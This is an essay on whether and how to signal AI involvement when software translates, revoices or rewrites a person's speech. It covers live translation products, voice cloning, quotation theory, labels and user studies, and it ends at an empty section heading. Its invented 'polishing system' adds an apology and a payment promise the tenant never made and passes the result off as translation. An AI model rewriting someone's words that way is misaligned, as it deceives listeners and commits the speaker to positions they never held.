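# Signalling machine mediation when AI translates, revoices or rephrases a person's speech

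## How a machine comes between a speaker and a listener

For most of history, people who shared no language needed an interpreter or translator to communicate. Software now does much of this work, and also does things interpreters never did. It can reproduce a speaker's own voice in a language the speaker has never learned, or reword a message within a single language so that it arrives shorter or more polite than the sender wrote it. People who have lost the ability to speak can type a sentence for a device to say aloud, sometimes in a copy of their former voice.

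Mediation here means any change that a system makes to the language, voice or wording between the speaker (the person who talks or writes) and the listener (the person who hears or reads the result). Revoicing replaces the sound of someone's speech with synthetic speech. Rephrasing changes their wording, tone or structure. The listener may get the result as though it came directly from the speaker, or may get it with a signal of mediation. A signal of mediation is any sign the listener can perceive that a system was involved, such as a label, a spoken notice or a voice that clearly belongs to nobody in the conversation. People disagree about how much signal there should be.

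In 2020 Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy defined the wider field, AI-mediated communication, as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve a communicative goal. Researchers still use this definition. It covers a translation, a suggested reply, and an email that a program wrote from a two-word instruction. It excludes a telephone line, which passes a message along unaltered, and a chatbot that talks on nobody's behalf.

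Machine translation is the oldest part of this field and probably still the largest. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of more than a billion users, almost none of them professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Few had formal training in it, and many relied on their own devices and public tools. Some machine translation happens covertly inside a website or another application, and the reader may not know that the text has been translated.

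### A tenant, a landlord and one sentence

In an invented example, a tenant who speaks Portuguese and a landlord who speaks only English are talking on a call through a translation system. The tenant says "Não consigo pagar antes do dia dez", roughly "I can't manage to pay before the tenth".

A faithful system outputs "I can't pay before the tenth". A faulty system outputs "I won't pay before the tenth", which turns an inability into a refusal. A polishing system, which its makers tuned to keep business calls pleasant, outputs "I apologise for the inconvenience and will pay on the tenth".

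The landlord knows no Portuguese and so can't tell which kind of system is running. Every kind produces fluent English in the first person, and if the system copies voices, the output sounds like the tenant. The tenant, who knows no English, can't tell either. A common check is to translate the output back into the speaker's language, but Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which this feedback raised users' confidence in the translation without improving the text they produced.

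### The usual chain

Most voice translation systems run three programs in sequence. A typical example is Interpreter, the translation agent in Microsoft's meeting software Teams. Microsoft says the first program converts speech into English text, the second translates that text into each listener's chosen language, and the third turns the translation into audio.

Speech recognition comes first, and it can get a word wrong, such as turning *dez* (ten) into *três* (three). It also loses information even when it makes no errors. Transcripts tend to leave out false starts and "um"s, and plain text doesn't show a shaking voice or a long pause. If the tenant says "Não... não consigo pagar" after several seconds of silence, the text may look the same as if they had said it briskly.

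A translation system could turn "can't" into "won't", and it has to make choices that the speaker never made. Teams translates through English, so a Portuguese sentence loses the difference between formal and informal "you" before it is translated into German, and the system then has to pick one. Microsoft warns that names, genders and technical terms may come out wrong. A professional translator would ask the client for a brief, which Carpuat and colleagues explain as instructions about what the translation is for and who will read it, but nobody supplies one on a live call.

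Timing also causes problems. DeepL's *Real-time voice-to-voice translation*, an account by the German translation company's research lab, explains that halfway through a sentence it is hard to know how the speaker will go on. A system can wait for the end, which slows the conversation, or translate at once and keep revising, which makes captions flicker. Spoken output makes this worse, because software can't take back words the listener has already heard. If a system speaks as soon as it has "Não consigo pagar", the landlord hears only "I can't pay" for a second or two, until the rest of the translation follows.

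Companies are quickly cutting the delay in machine translation of speech. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* that Google's newest translation model starts speaking in under two seconds, while its predecessor took more than three. DeepL announced on 26 November that its new model halves the delay (*DeepL introduces Aure v2, its fastest Voice AI translation model*, 2026). Both companies say accuracy also improved, so a shorter wait needn't mean more wrong guesses, even though the model has heard less of the sentence when it starts translating.

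The last program, speech synthesis, produces the voice that the listener hears as the speaker's. This voice can be generic, resembling nobody in particular, or cloned to resemble the speaker. To clone a voice, software identifies its characteristics (pitch, timbre, manner of speaking) from a sample and applies them to new words. The sample can be very short. Teams, for example, analyses brief stretches of the speaker's talk during the meeting and, Microsoft says, stores none of them.

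This last step can also restore some of what the transcript lost. According to Technologist's *DeepL übersetzt jetzt auch Stimme, Tonfall und Emotionen* (2026), DeepL's newer models carry over intonation, rhythm and pace, so that a question still sounds like a question and hesitation stays audible. But the hesitation in the output is a reconstruction. Because word order differs between languages, a pause before one word in Portuguese may fall before a different word in English and seem to cast doubt on something else. Google's *Learn about Speech Translation* also warns users about unexpected accents, some unintelligible words, and a voice style that may change when different people speak.

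### Direct models and rewriting models

Newer direct speech-to-speech models do without the chain. They turn spoken audio into translated audio without having to convert all of it to text first. Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, a live audio model, in June 2026. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes it as generating speech continuously, a few seconds behind the speaker, while preserving intonation, pacing and pitch.

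In principle a direct model can keep the tenant's hesitation because it never converts the sentence to text, but its errors are harder to trace. With a chain, somebody can look at the transcript and see whether the recogniser or the translator produced "won't". Captions don't necessarily help, because those in Google's meeting software match the translated audio, so a landlord who hears "I won't pay" will also read "I won't pay".

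Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can rephrase a message as well as translate it. They can make it friendlier, firmer or half as long, whether or not it crosses a language. This rewriting can happen wherever there is text, whether before, during or after translation, and nothing in the method limits it to tone. A model told to "make this polite" produces text that resembles a polite message, and polite messages about late rent often contain an apology and a date, which is how the polishing system comes to add a promise. Carpuat and colleagues point out that when a general-purpose language model does the translating, translation can become one hidden step in a longer task, which makes its reliability even harder to judge.

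### What people are using in late 2026

Live voice translation is now an ordinary feature of meeting software and phones. Products differ in whose voice the listener hears and in who finds out that a machine is involved.

In October 2026 Google (2026) extended speech translation in Meet, its video-meeting program, to 63 languages in any combination. Speakers choose whether Meet translates them for others. The translation plays over the original speech and imitates the speaker's tone and cadence. Google (2026) explained in February that this makes it easier to tell who is speaking, and in its help text it promises speakers a translation "in a voice like yours". A symbol on the speaker's tile shows that a translation is under way, and users are supposed to wait for it to disappear before they answer. In November, *Google Meet live translation (2026)*, written for a competitor, reported that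 Google's documentation still described both the imitated voice and the symbol (Mind.com Team, 2026). The model that began rolling out on 2 December takes this imitation further. McNeal reports Google's claim that it leads on similarity to the speaker's voice.

Teams offers both kinds of voice. Speakers can have Interpreter simulate their own or can pick a preset one with a name such as Ava or Andrew. Microsoft's *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization* gives simulation as the default and strongly recommends that administrators keep it, so a speaker who never opens the settings will usually go out as a clone. The aim, in Microsoft's words, is for others to hear translations "as if they're speaking their language directly". At the same time Teams puts an indicator on the video feed of anyone whose speech it is translating, and even participants who have not turned Interpreter on can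 see it. It exists partly to stop people talking over a translation that others are still hearing. It tells them that translation is happening; Microsoft's description mentions no separate notice that the voice is a simulation. An update that Microsoft scheduled for July 2026 gives each speaker a distinct voice, again to help listeners tell people apart. (A set of different generic voices could do that job too, so the need to distinguish speakers doesn't by itself require cloning.)

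DeepL sells voice translation for meetings, in-person conversations and customer support lines. Technologist reported in September that it could preserve the speaker's voice in 14 of the more than 30 languages for which it offers spoken translation. In November DeepL (2026) introduced its Aure model as its most lifelike yet. DeepL's *Real-time, voice-to-voice translation is here* describes hearing colleagues "just as if they were speaking your choice of language" and doesn't mention notifying the listener. The lack of notice could matter more on a support line than in a meeting, since the caller may never have met the person at the other end.

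On an ordinary phone call, starting Apple's Live Translation alerts both parties that translation is on, and the other person then hears a spoken translation, according to Apple's *Use Live Translation on iPhone*. On FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, the translation appears as captions and the voices are unchanged. With AirPods, Apple's earphones, the wearer hears a translation of what someone in front of them is saying. Four bilingual speakers tried this for Which?'s *We tested Apple’s Live Translation feature* and found it distracting to hear the person and Siri, Apple's assistant, at the same time. The two voices would be hard to confuse, though.

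In person, the speaker may be the one who doesn't know that a machine is translating. A listener wearing AirPods has switched the translation on, but the person talking to them may see only earphones. The wearer's reply is easier to recognise as a translation because, as Apple's *Translate in-person conversations with AirPods* describes, it appears on the phone's screen or plays through its loudspeaker. Google's Translate app allows a similar one-sided arrangement, in which a tourist holds the phone to one ear and follows a Spanish guide in English.

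Dubbing recorded video uses much the same technology under less time pressure, because the software can process the whole recording before it produces any speech. Developers can also build dubbing, calling and broadcasting tools on Google's models, and they largely decide what notice the audience sees or hears. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to all the audio its models generate. Software can detect the watermark, which may help trace synthetic audio later, but people can't hear it, so it doesn't alert listeners during a call.

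This leaves little to check afterwards. Teams recordings contain only the original audio, and Teams keeps translated transcripts only while the meeting lasts. Meet doesn't offer speech translation in recordings. If the tenant and the landlord disagree a week later about what they agreed, a recording from either program will contain the Portuguese sentence but not the translated "I won't".

### Who is speaking when a machine speaks

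The word "speaker" covers several roles that one person usually fills. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated them in his 1979 essay "Footing". The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and whom they commit. People often divide these roles. For example, a press officer may read out a statement that a speechwriter drafted and that commits the minister.

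When a system translates the tenant's call, the machine is the animator of the English sentence, meaning that it produces the speech the landlord hears. The landlord can hear that a machine is speaking if the voice is generic, but a cloned voice makes the tenant seem to be speaking a sentence the tenant could not pronounce.

Authorship is harder to assign, because the tenant chose the Portuguese words and the system chose the English ones. In the faithful version, the tenant's words left the system little choice (it might have picked "I'm not able to"), and most people would probably still call the tenant the author of what matters. In the polishing version, the system added the apology and the promise.

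The landlord will treat the tenant as principal whichever version comes out, because that is what "I" ordinarily means. This is correct for "I can't pay before the tenth". "I won't pay before the tenth" expresses a position that nobody in the conversation holds, but the landlord will still attribute it to the tenant. The polished sentence may do the most lasting damage because it sounds like good news. A tenant who can't pay before the tenth might pay on the twelfth, or pay only half. If the money arrives on the twelfth, the landlord will remember a promise, possibly heard in the tenant's own voice, that the tenant never made.

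## What each form of presentation tells the listener

A landlord who hears "I can't pay before the tenth" in fluent English on the phone will normally assume that the tenant chose the words, made the sound, stands behind the content and speaks English. The first three assumptions correspond to Goffman's roles of author, animator and principal. The fourth falls outside those roles, but it matters in practice because a landlord who thinks the tenant speaks English may follow up with an English contract and expect the tenant to understand it.

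If the translation is faithful, the landlord is right about the content and roughly right about the words, but wrong about the sound and the language. If the system has turned "can't" into "won't", the landlord is wrong about the content and the words too. The landlord's assumptions depend a good deal on how the system presents its output.

### Why "I" need not deceive

The word "I" probably isn't what misleads listeners when a machine speaks for someone, because people often say "I" on another person's behalf. Suppose a tenant tells a friend about a call with the landlord over rent: "He goes, I want it by the first, and I said I can't." The first "I" is the landlord, and the friend understands that.

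The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in their 1990 paper "Quotations as Demonstrations" that quoting is a kind of demonstrating, in which the quoter acts out part of what somebody said. A person can describe a limp in words, or demonstrate it by limping. Mossop (2003), in *A Socially Neutral Definition of Translating*, illustrates the difference with a speaker called Gwendolyn. Someone quoting her can describe her slowness by adding that she spoke slowly, or demonstrate it by dragging out her words.

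A demonstration reproduces only some features of what it depicts. In *Huydecoper verkoopt zijn huid*, an essay in Dutch on how translators speak, the translation scholar Theo Hermans gives the example of someone who mimics a left-handed tennis player's serve while holding the racket in the right hand. The audience doesn't conclude that the player is right-handed. Someone quoting can likewise choose whether to reproduce the speaker's pitch, formality, speech defects, content, language or exact words. They can also reproduce the illocutionary force, meaning what the speaker was doing in speaking, such as promising or refusing. Mossop points out that lawyers, scholars and journalists often have to reproduce the exact words, but that most everyday quoting doesn't require them.

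This means a quotation can be in a different language from the original. When a writer puts "I'll get it translated by tomorrow" in quotation marks and adds "said Gwendolyn in French", the writer demonstrates the promise but only describes the language, so readers understand that Gwendolyn didn't say it in English. Mossop concludes that translating is literally quoting. On this view, the translator is a reporter who acts out the original for people who couldn't follow it, and "I" refers to the person quoted.

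The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to putting translated speech in quotation marks. Hermans recounts his example of a Frenchman, Jean, who says in French that triangles have three sides. Goodman argued that if a translator writes "John said" followed by an English sentence in quotation marks, readers get the false impression that Jean spoke in English.

As an account of how people read "said Gwendolyn in French", this seems wrong, because "in French" prevents the false impression. But if the writer leaves those two words out, Goodman has a point, and the landlord on an unmarked call is in much the same position. So whether "I" misleads depends on whether the listener can tell that a quotation is going on. People usually mark where a demonstration starts and stops, in Hermans's summary of Clark and Gerrig, so that nobody mistakes it for an ordinary action. Writers have quotation marks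 for this. Speakers have no obvious equivalent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation. (In the tenant's story, "he goes" and "I said" did the work, probably with some help from tone of voice.)

When a human interprets, listeners can usually tell from the setting that they are hearing a translation. Conference listeners wear headphones and people in a courtroom can see the interpreter next to the witness, so, as Mossop notes, they recognise a translation automatically. Professional interpreters can therefore routinely say "I" when speaking for a client. The landlord on the phone can't see anybody, so a signal of mediation, if there is one, has to serve as the quotation marks.

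According to Hermans, Clark and Gerrig also held that quoters are responsible only for how they present the features they mean to depict, while the original speaker is responsible for the content. So if a human interpreter mistakenly says "I won't pay", the landlord will blame the tenant for refusing and then, once the mistake comes out, the interpreter for misquoting. When software does the interpreting, there is nobody on the call to blame for the misquotation.

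Mossop would go further and deny that the software is quoting at all. He wrote that a translation program is an elaborate calculator and "is not demonstrating anything". He had the rule-based and statistical systems of 2003 in mind, and he has since modified his views on how to define translation, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to current models. Whether the software is quoting probably makes little difference to the listener, since a landlord who knows that a program is translating will take "I" to mean the tenant.

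### "He says he can't pay"

A reported rendering attributes the speech within the sentence itself, so no listener could mistake "he says he can't pay before the tenth" for the tenant's own words. The drawback is that it describes what the tenant said instead of demonstrating it, so Mossop doesn't count it as translating, though he accepts that working translators do it. The wording also belongs partly to the reporter, and Hermans argues that the reporter takes on some responsibility for it.

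Reported speech is also clumsy because the system has to choose between "he" and "she", which *não consigo* ("I can't") leaves open. If the tenant explains that a brother usually covers the rent and is short this month, the second "he" in "he says he can't pay" could mean the tenant or the brother.

Bot, in *Dialogue interpreting as a specific case of reported speech*, studied six videotaped psychotherapy sessions with interpreters and found that interpreters who report a person's speech may add a reporting verb such as "he says", usually at the start, and may change the pronoun. They can make either change without the other. "He says, I can't pay before the tenth" keeps the original speaker's "I" and still makes clear that the words are someone else's. A translation system could do this too, although hearing "he says" on every turn would get tiresome in a long conversation.

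### Whose voice, and what happens to the original

A generic voice can stand in for quotation marks only if the listener notices that it isn't the speaker's. A landlord who has talked to the tenant before would notice at once, but one who has never met the tenant might take a natural-sounding preset voice for the tenant's own, which leaves the same impression as a clone. Listeners could once recognize synthetic speech by its robotic sound, but now they often can't.

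Cloning makes the biggest difference to people who know the speaker. They recognise the voice, which is ordinarily good evidence of who is talking and what languages that person speaks. Someone who hears a friend's voice in fluent English will conclude that the friend speaks English.

Quotation theory doesn't rule out treating a cloned voice as quotation. Pitch is on Clark and Gerrig's list of things a quoter can demonstrate, and a good mimic can reproduce a voice without fooling anyone. But a mimic's audience knows the mimic is there and can usually tell which features are put on, while listeners can't tell which features of a cloned voice imitate the speaker. If the landlord hears a catch in the voice before "can't", it may be the tenant's, the system may have moved it from another part of the sentence, or it may be a glitch.

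A cloned voice can also hide contradictions that would otherwise reveal the translation. In a chapter of Riccardi's *Translation Studies* (2002), Hermans imagines a conference speaker who announces, "This is me speaking and not the interpreter". When the interpreter translates this, the statement becomes false and the audience notices the second voice. If the translation were delivered in a clone of the speaker's voice, the false statement would sound true.

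Some contradictions survive even cloning. Hermans (1998), in *Translation's Representations*, discusses a passage where Descartes explains why he is writing in French and not Latin. The Latin translation leaves the sentence out. An English edition keeps it, so readers find an English sentence declaring itself to be French and have to remind themselves that they're reading a translation. The tenant could produce the same jolt by saying "I don't speak English". (On an unmarked call, the landlord might take this for a joke.)

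Whether the original speech stays audible also matters. Dubbing replaces it with new speech, which the dubbers try to fit to the lip movements on screen. Voice-over keeps the original at low volume underneath the translation, as news programmes often do with foreign interviewees. Subtitling leaves the sound unchanged and adds a written translation.

On a video call with subtitles, the landlord hears the tenant speaking Portuguese, with each hesitation in its original place, and reads the English. The landlord rightly believes that the tenant made the sound and has no reason to think the tenant was speaking English. Voice-over has much the same effect, except that the hesitations are harder to hear. Google Meet's live translation is technically a voice-over because it plays over the original speech, but it imitates the speaker, so the listener hears two versions of the same voice, each in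 a different language.

Dubbing removes the original speech, leaving the speaker's mouth as the main clue. Hermans observes in his chapter in Riccardi that when the words and lips don't match, viewers realise that the person on screen isn't speaking the words they hear. Software that alters the lip movements removes this clue too, so anyone who looks at the tenant's face to check who is talking will see the tenant apparently speaking English.

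Keeping the original audible also lets somebody check the translation against it. A Brazilian neighbour in the room with the landlord could hear *não consigo* under a voice-over and point out that "won't" is wrong. Dubbing replaces the original speech, so the neighbour would have nothing to compare the translation with.

### Labels, notices, tones, delays and watermarks

A label such as "Translated from Portuguese by AI" works roughly like "said Gwendolyn in French". Hermans argues that even a bare notice that a text is a translation puts the whole text in quotation marks. *Polyphony in Translation and Polyphony in Novel* explains that, in a later book, he separates the framing of a translation, such as a preface or a publisher's note, from the translated text embedded in it. A label is part of the framing, and it changes how the landlord takes "I won't pay" without changing the words.

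A "translated" label also raises expectations. People expect a translator to restate the original without additions, omissions or distortions, which Hermans, following Brian Harris, calls the "honest spokesperson" norm. Hermans himself thinks no translation can fully live up to it, and that people declare a translation equivalent to its original rather than discovering that it is. The landlord probably won't be thinking about that. To most people "translated" means "this is what the tenant said", so the label may make the landlord more confident about the content. The label would be seriously misleading on the polishing system's output, which contains an invented apology and promise, even though the system did translate the sentence.

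A spoken notice gives the same information to someone who isn't looking at a screen, but it usually comes only once. Mossop points out that readers of a translated novel can see the translator's name on the title page and still forget about the translation once absorbed in the story. Listeners may likewise forget a notice given at the start of a long call, and anyone who joins late will miss it. A tone is clear to people who have learned what it means, but others may think the call is being recorded.

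Delay is a poor signal because it has many possible causes. If a landlord asks "When can you pay?" and hears two seconds of silence, the cause could be the translation, a bad connection or a tenant who doesn't want to answer, and a worried landlord may well assume the last. A landlord who knows about the translation has a harmless explanation for the silence. Companies are also working hard to get rid of the delay.

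A watermark that only software can read doesn't change what the landlord believes during the call. Detecting it later wouldn't show what the tenant said either, because "I can't pay" and "I won't pay" would carry the same watermark.

### The forms compared

In the table, "yes" means that the form encourages a listener with no other information to believe the statement about the speaker, and "no effect" means that it does not change the listener's belief.

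| Form | Chose these words | Made this sound | Speaks this language | Stands behind the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person rendering | Yes | Yes, if spoken | Yes | Yes |
| Reported rendering | Only the gist | No | Probably not | Yes, on the reporter's word |
| Cloned voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generic voice that the listener recognises as generic | No effect | No | Some doubt | No effect |
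| Generic voice that the listener takes for the speaker's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original audio replaced (dubbing) | Yes | Yes, unless the lips don't match | Yes, unless the lips don't match | Yes |
| Original audio lowered (voice-over) | Chose the original words | Only the sound underneath | Probably not | Yes |
| Original audio kept, with subtitles | Chose the original words | Yes, and correctly | Probably not | Yes |
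| Altered lip movements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text label, "translated" | Chose the original words | No, if the listener thinks it through | Probably not | Yes |
| Spoken notice, "translated" | As for a label, while the listener remembers it | As for a label | As for a label | Yes |
| Tone | No effect unless the listener knows its meaning | Same | Same | No effect |
| Delay | No effect | Slight doubt | Slight doubt | Possible doubt, if it sounds like reluctance |
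| Watermark for software only | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The entry in the language column can't be stronger than "probably not", because the tenant might speak decent English but prefer Portuguese when money is involved.

The last column of the table hardly changes, whichever of the three systems handles the tenant's call. With the faithful system, an unmarked cloned voice leaves the landlord with false beliefs about the sound and the language, which either a label or an obviously generic voice largely corrects. With the faulty system, the same signals correct the same two beliefs, but the landlord still thinks the tenant refused to pay. With the polishing system, the landlord still thinks the tenant made a promise. Most signals of mediation correct beliefs about how the speech was produced, but a dispute over the rent would depend on what the tenant meant.

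A few forms tell the listener slightly more. "He says he won't pay" reminds the landlord that an intermediary is reporting the speaker's words and may have got them wrong. Voice-over and subtitles leave the original speech audible, so a listener who understands the language can check the translation.

### Overt and covert translation

Translation scholars argued about how visible a translation should be long before voice cloning existed. The linguist Juliane House (2001) distinguishes overt from covert translation in *Translation Quality Assessment* and traces the idea to the philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher.

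An overt translation is openly a translation, and the translator's work is visible in it. House describes it as language mention rather than language use. ("The rent is due" uses the word "rent", while "'rent' has four letters" mentions it.) The translator presents part of another conversation, from another culture, and the new audience can "eavesdrop" on it. The translation stays close to the original's wording and style.

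A covert translation is language use, meant to do for its readers what the original did for the original readers. Baumgarten (2026) writes in *(C)overt translation* that it appears to be an original text. An instruction manual is a good candidate, since few people care what language it was first written in. To achieve the same effect as the original, the translator may apply what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to how its new readers usually communicate. Studies have found, for instance, that German and English speakers prefer different levels of directness and explicitness. House calls covert translation "more deceptive" than overt, but she treats both as legitimate and thinks the choice depends on the purpose and the readers.

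A covert translation of the tenant's sentence might be "I'm afraid I can't pay before the tenth". The tenant never mentioned being afraid, but English speakers often cushion bad news this way, and the landlord won't infer anything from it. House limits such changes by asking translators to assume that the two cultures are compatible unless they have evidence otherwise, and to rely on research rather than intuition. If they filter the text arbitrarily or give it a new purpose, she calls the result a version, not a translation. An overt version has a special purpose openly added to it, as in an abstract or an edition for children. A covert version results when a translator tries to preserve the original's function but filters the text arbitrarily. The polishing system doesn't quite match either description, because it adds a purpose, keeping calls pleasant, but doesn't do so openly. Its output,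 with the invented promise, is still a version in House's sense, but it is presented to the landlord as a translation.

Her distinction doesn't correspond exactly to whether a translation is labelled. "Covert" describes how the translator writes the text, so a company can label a covert translation. Teams does something like this when it combines a simulated voice with an indicator on the video. Overt translation is also an awkward fit for a live call, because the tenant is talking directly to the landlord, who isn't overhearing words meant for someone else.

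### What a label cancels

Systems often combine these forms, and a combination can affect listeners differently from each form alone. One common combination is a first-person translation in a cloned voice with "Translated by AI" on the screen. A label cancels an assumption if its readers no longer have a reason to make that assumption.

This label corrects the assumption that the tenant was speaking English. It should also correct the assumption that the tenant produced the sound, since a person speaking Portuguese can't have pronounced an English sentence. But the landlord has to work that out while hearing a voice that sounds like the tenant's, because the label mentions only translation. "Translated by AI in a simulated voice" would make this explicit. Even then, the landlord might reasonably still attribute the warmth or irritation in the voice to the tenant, and on some systems that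 would be partly right.

The label changes the landlord's assumption about the tenant's words, but not about their content. The landlord now thinks the tenant chose Portuguese words that mean the same as these English ones. If the output was "I won't pay", a landlord who has read the label, understood it and kept it in mind throughout will still believe that the tenant refused.

Adding "may contain errors" would help a little, but it would lower the landlord's confidence in the whole call equally, including the date, which the system got right. The landlord needs to know that "won't" is doubtful, which a label covering the whole call can't show.

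Replacing the clone with an obviously generic voice makes the combination more reliable, because every sentence reminds the landlord that a machine is translating, and the landlord doesn't have to look at the screen. Playing the tenant's Portuguese underneath has a similar effect. A reported rendering in a cloned voice would be absurd, because the landlord would hear the tenant's own voice say "he says he can't pay".

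A written message has no voice, so readers rely more on the label to know it was translated. Without it, "I can't pay before the tenth" looks like something the tenant typed in English. Mossop observed that readers of unmarked documents suspect a translation only when they come across clearly unidiomatic language, which fluent machine translation rarely contains.

The label "Translated and reworded by AI" goes further than the others because it removes the assumption that the tenant chose equivalent words. It would accurately describe the polishing system, but the landlord would have to ask the tenant to find out whether the apology and the promise were the tenant's ideas in nicer language or were invented by the machine.

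A label can also make listeners doubt assumptions that are correct. Suppose a tenant who has lost the ability to speak types "I can't pay before the tenth" during a call to the landlord, and a device says it aloud in a copy of the tenant's former voice. The tenant chose the words, knows the language and stands behind the content, so the landlord's only mistake is to think the tenant is speaking aloud. The label "AI-generated speech" would correct that mistake, but it might also make the landlord wonder whether a program had written the sentence. "Typed by the caller and spoken by a device" would correct the mistake without raising that doubt.

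## The case for leaving mediation unmarked

Some people argue that systems should often leave the machine's part unmarked, because a conversation goes better when a translation sounds like the person talking and because speakers should decide who learns how they produced their words. When a tenant types and a device speaks the words to a landlord, the label "AI-generated speech" may mislead the landlord more than no label would.

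### Following who is talking

Suppose the tenant's brother joins the call. The tenant says the rent will be late, the brother offers to cover half, and the tenant objects. If the software uses one generic English voice for both of them, the landlord may think the tenant made the offer. Giving each person a different preset voice would help, but the landlord would have to learn which voice belongs to whom, and the tenant would still sound like a stranger. Cloning each speaker's own voice avoids both problems. On this view, constant reminders of the machine would also shift the landlord's attention from the tenant to the software.

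*Same Voice, Different Language* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the voice matters. Its 45 participants were adults who were native Chinese speakers or bilingual in Chinese and English. Nearly all rated their own English as intermediate or advanced, and three quarters had a postgraduate degree. Each watched a scripted two-and-a-half-minute video in which a man and a woman with blurred faces planned weekend activities in an online meeting.

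Each participant watched four versions of the meeting, in an order that varied between participants, and answered questions after each one. One version had the original English speech. The other three had a Chinese machine translation, spoken by a single gender-neutral voice, by a generic male and a generic female voice, or by clones of the two speakers' voices. The average ratings were roughly as follows.

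| Rating | Original English | One neutral voice | Generic male and female voices | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1–9, lower is easier) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Ease of understanding the speech (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| How stimulating and novel it felt (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Credibility and likability of the speakers (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Engagement (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
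| Preference for real work meetings (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

The clones beat both kinds of generic speech on every measure in the table, all by statistically significant margins. They scored 6.0 for overall experience, against 4.5 for the original speech. Participants rated the original speech the most natural, at 6.3 against 5.6 for the clones, though this difference was not statistically significant. Some still preferred the original speech because it sounded real and conveyed genuine emotion.

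The comparison with the original speech is weak evidence about cloning, because the language changed along with the voice, and native Chinese speakers will usually find a meeting easier to follow in Chinese. Comparing the clones with the generic voices is fairer, since all of them spoke Chinese. The generic male and female voices were also easy to tell apart, so the clones' advantage over them can't come only from knowing which of two people is talking.

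The preference for the cloned voices may not come from resemblance either. Ma and colleagues made the clones with one speech program and the generic voices with another, so participants may have just liked the first program better. About half of them also heard the clones before the real voices, so they couldn't yet judge the likeness. The study shows that listeners liked these particular cloned voices, but it's weaker evidence that they need to hear the speaker's own voice.

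Ma and colleagues base their conclusion that voice cloning improves comprehension on how easy participants said the speech was to understand. They gave a quiz after each viewing but don't report the scores. Participants also only watched the speakers, without asking questions or interrupting, so the study can't show whether cloned voices help people respond to each other.

Most importantly, the study varied the voice but not the disclosure, so it did not compare labelled clones with unlabelled ones. Participants probably knew that a machine was involved, because the consent procedure covered voice cloning and the researchers warned them that synthetic speech might contain audible flaws. They also heard the same two people hold the same conversation in two languages. If they liked the clones while knowing this, a label may not make listeners like them much less. Ma and colleagues recommend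 making cloned voices the default in meeting software and marking them with clear indicators such as visual badges.

A familiar voice may also convey less of a person's personality than one might expect. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, asked 17 students to rate their lecturer's personality from memory, and 65 people to do the same for a social media creator they followed. Participants then rated a virtual character that spoke in a clone of that person's voice or of a stranger's. With the familiar voice, the students' ratings of the character came closer to their ratings of the lecturer on likability and agreeableness. In the larger study, the familiar voice brought the ratings closer only on extraversion. Participants often recognised the voice, but many commented that the character seemed artificial.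 A cloned voice might convey more personality on a translated call, where it belongs to the person talking.

The presence argument is therefore a reason to use a pleasant, distinctive voice, possibly a clone, and to avoid signals that interrupt, such as a spoken notice before every sentence. But it gives little reason to leave out a small badge on the screen. The landlord has a good reason to want one, because someone who knows that a machine is translating can ask "Do you mean you can't, or you won't?" before taking offence.

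### The voice a person has

One argument for letting speakers decide whether to disclose AI mediation is that people often get help with their words and rarely have to announce it. Nobody expects a letter writer to mention that their daughter checked the spelling. This argument applies whether or not cloned voices help anyone follow a meeting. A compulsory notice can also reveal that a speaker has a disability or grew up speaking another language, since some people use AI for those reasons.

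Speech-generating devices are the clearest case for leaving mediation unmarked. People who can't rely on their own speech, for example because of cerebral palsy, a stroke or motor neurone disease, enter words by touch, switch or eye movement, and the device says them aloud. In person, the device is usually in plain sight, so the listener would learn nothing new from a notice. On the phone, a notice might reveal to a stranger that the caller is disabled. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) points out that people with communication disabilities may have no way to convey highly sensitive information without technology. A compulsory notice would therefore accompany everything they said through the device, including private statements such as a marriage proposal.

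Some users get back a voice close to the one they lost. In voice banking, a person records speech, often before losing the ability to speak, and software builds a synthetic voice from the recordings. This doesn't work for people who have never spoken reliably, and even users who bank a voice sometimes find the result slightly wrong in a way they can't explain. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 device users, most of them American, and interviewed six. One respondent had worked with a speech therapist to match a device's pitch and tone to recordings from before a stroke, and called it "emotional but worth it".

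A voice can become someone's own without resembling them. One of the six, an Argentine man, had spoken since his late teens through "Rodrigo", a stock Mexican voice, and had built a radio career with it. When he sent friends samples of new Argentine voices, closer to his background, they told him "that's not you". Rodrigo is a generic voice by any technical definition, but to the people who know this man it is how he sounds, and a label calling it artificial would not convey that.

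Other users want something different. A Black American man told Weinberg and colleagues that his device sounded like "a white man and a robot". One non-binary respondent didn't care much about sounding human and rather liked the idea of confusing people about their gender. If speakers should decide how they sound, some will choose an obviously synthetic voice. So the argument supports giving speakers a choice, not hiding the machine by default.

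A visible machine can also make listeners doubt the person. Tobias Weinberg, who led that study, lost his speech as a teenager and usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how he trained a language model on seven months of his messages and then used it for three months to suggest continuations of his sentences. People reading along could see the suggestions before he had accepted any. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me". He had accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. This is one man's account of his own experience, but it shows how a constant signal can cast doubt on words that the person wrote alone.

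### Who can check the words

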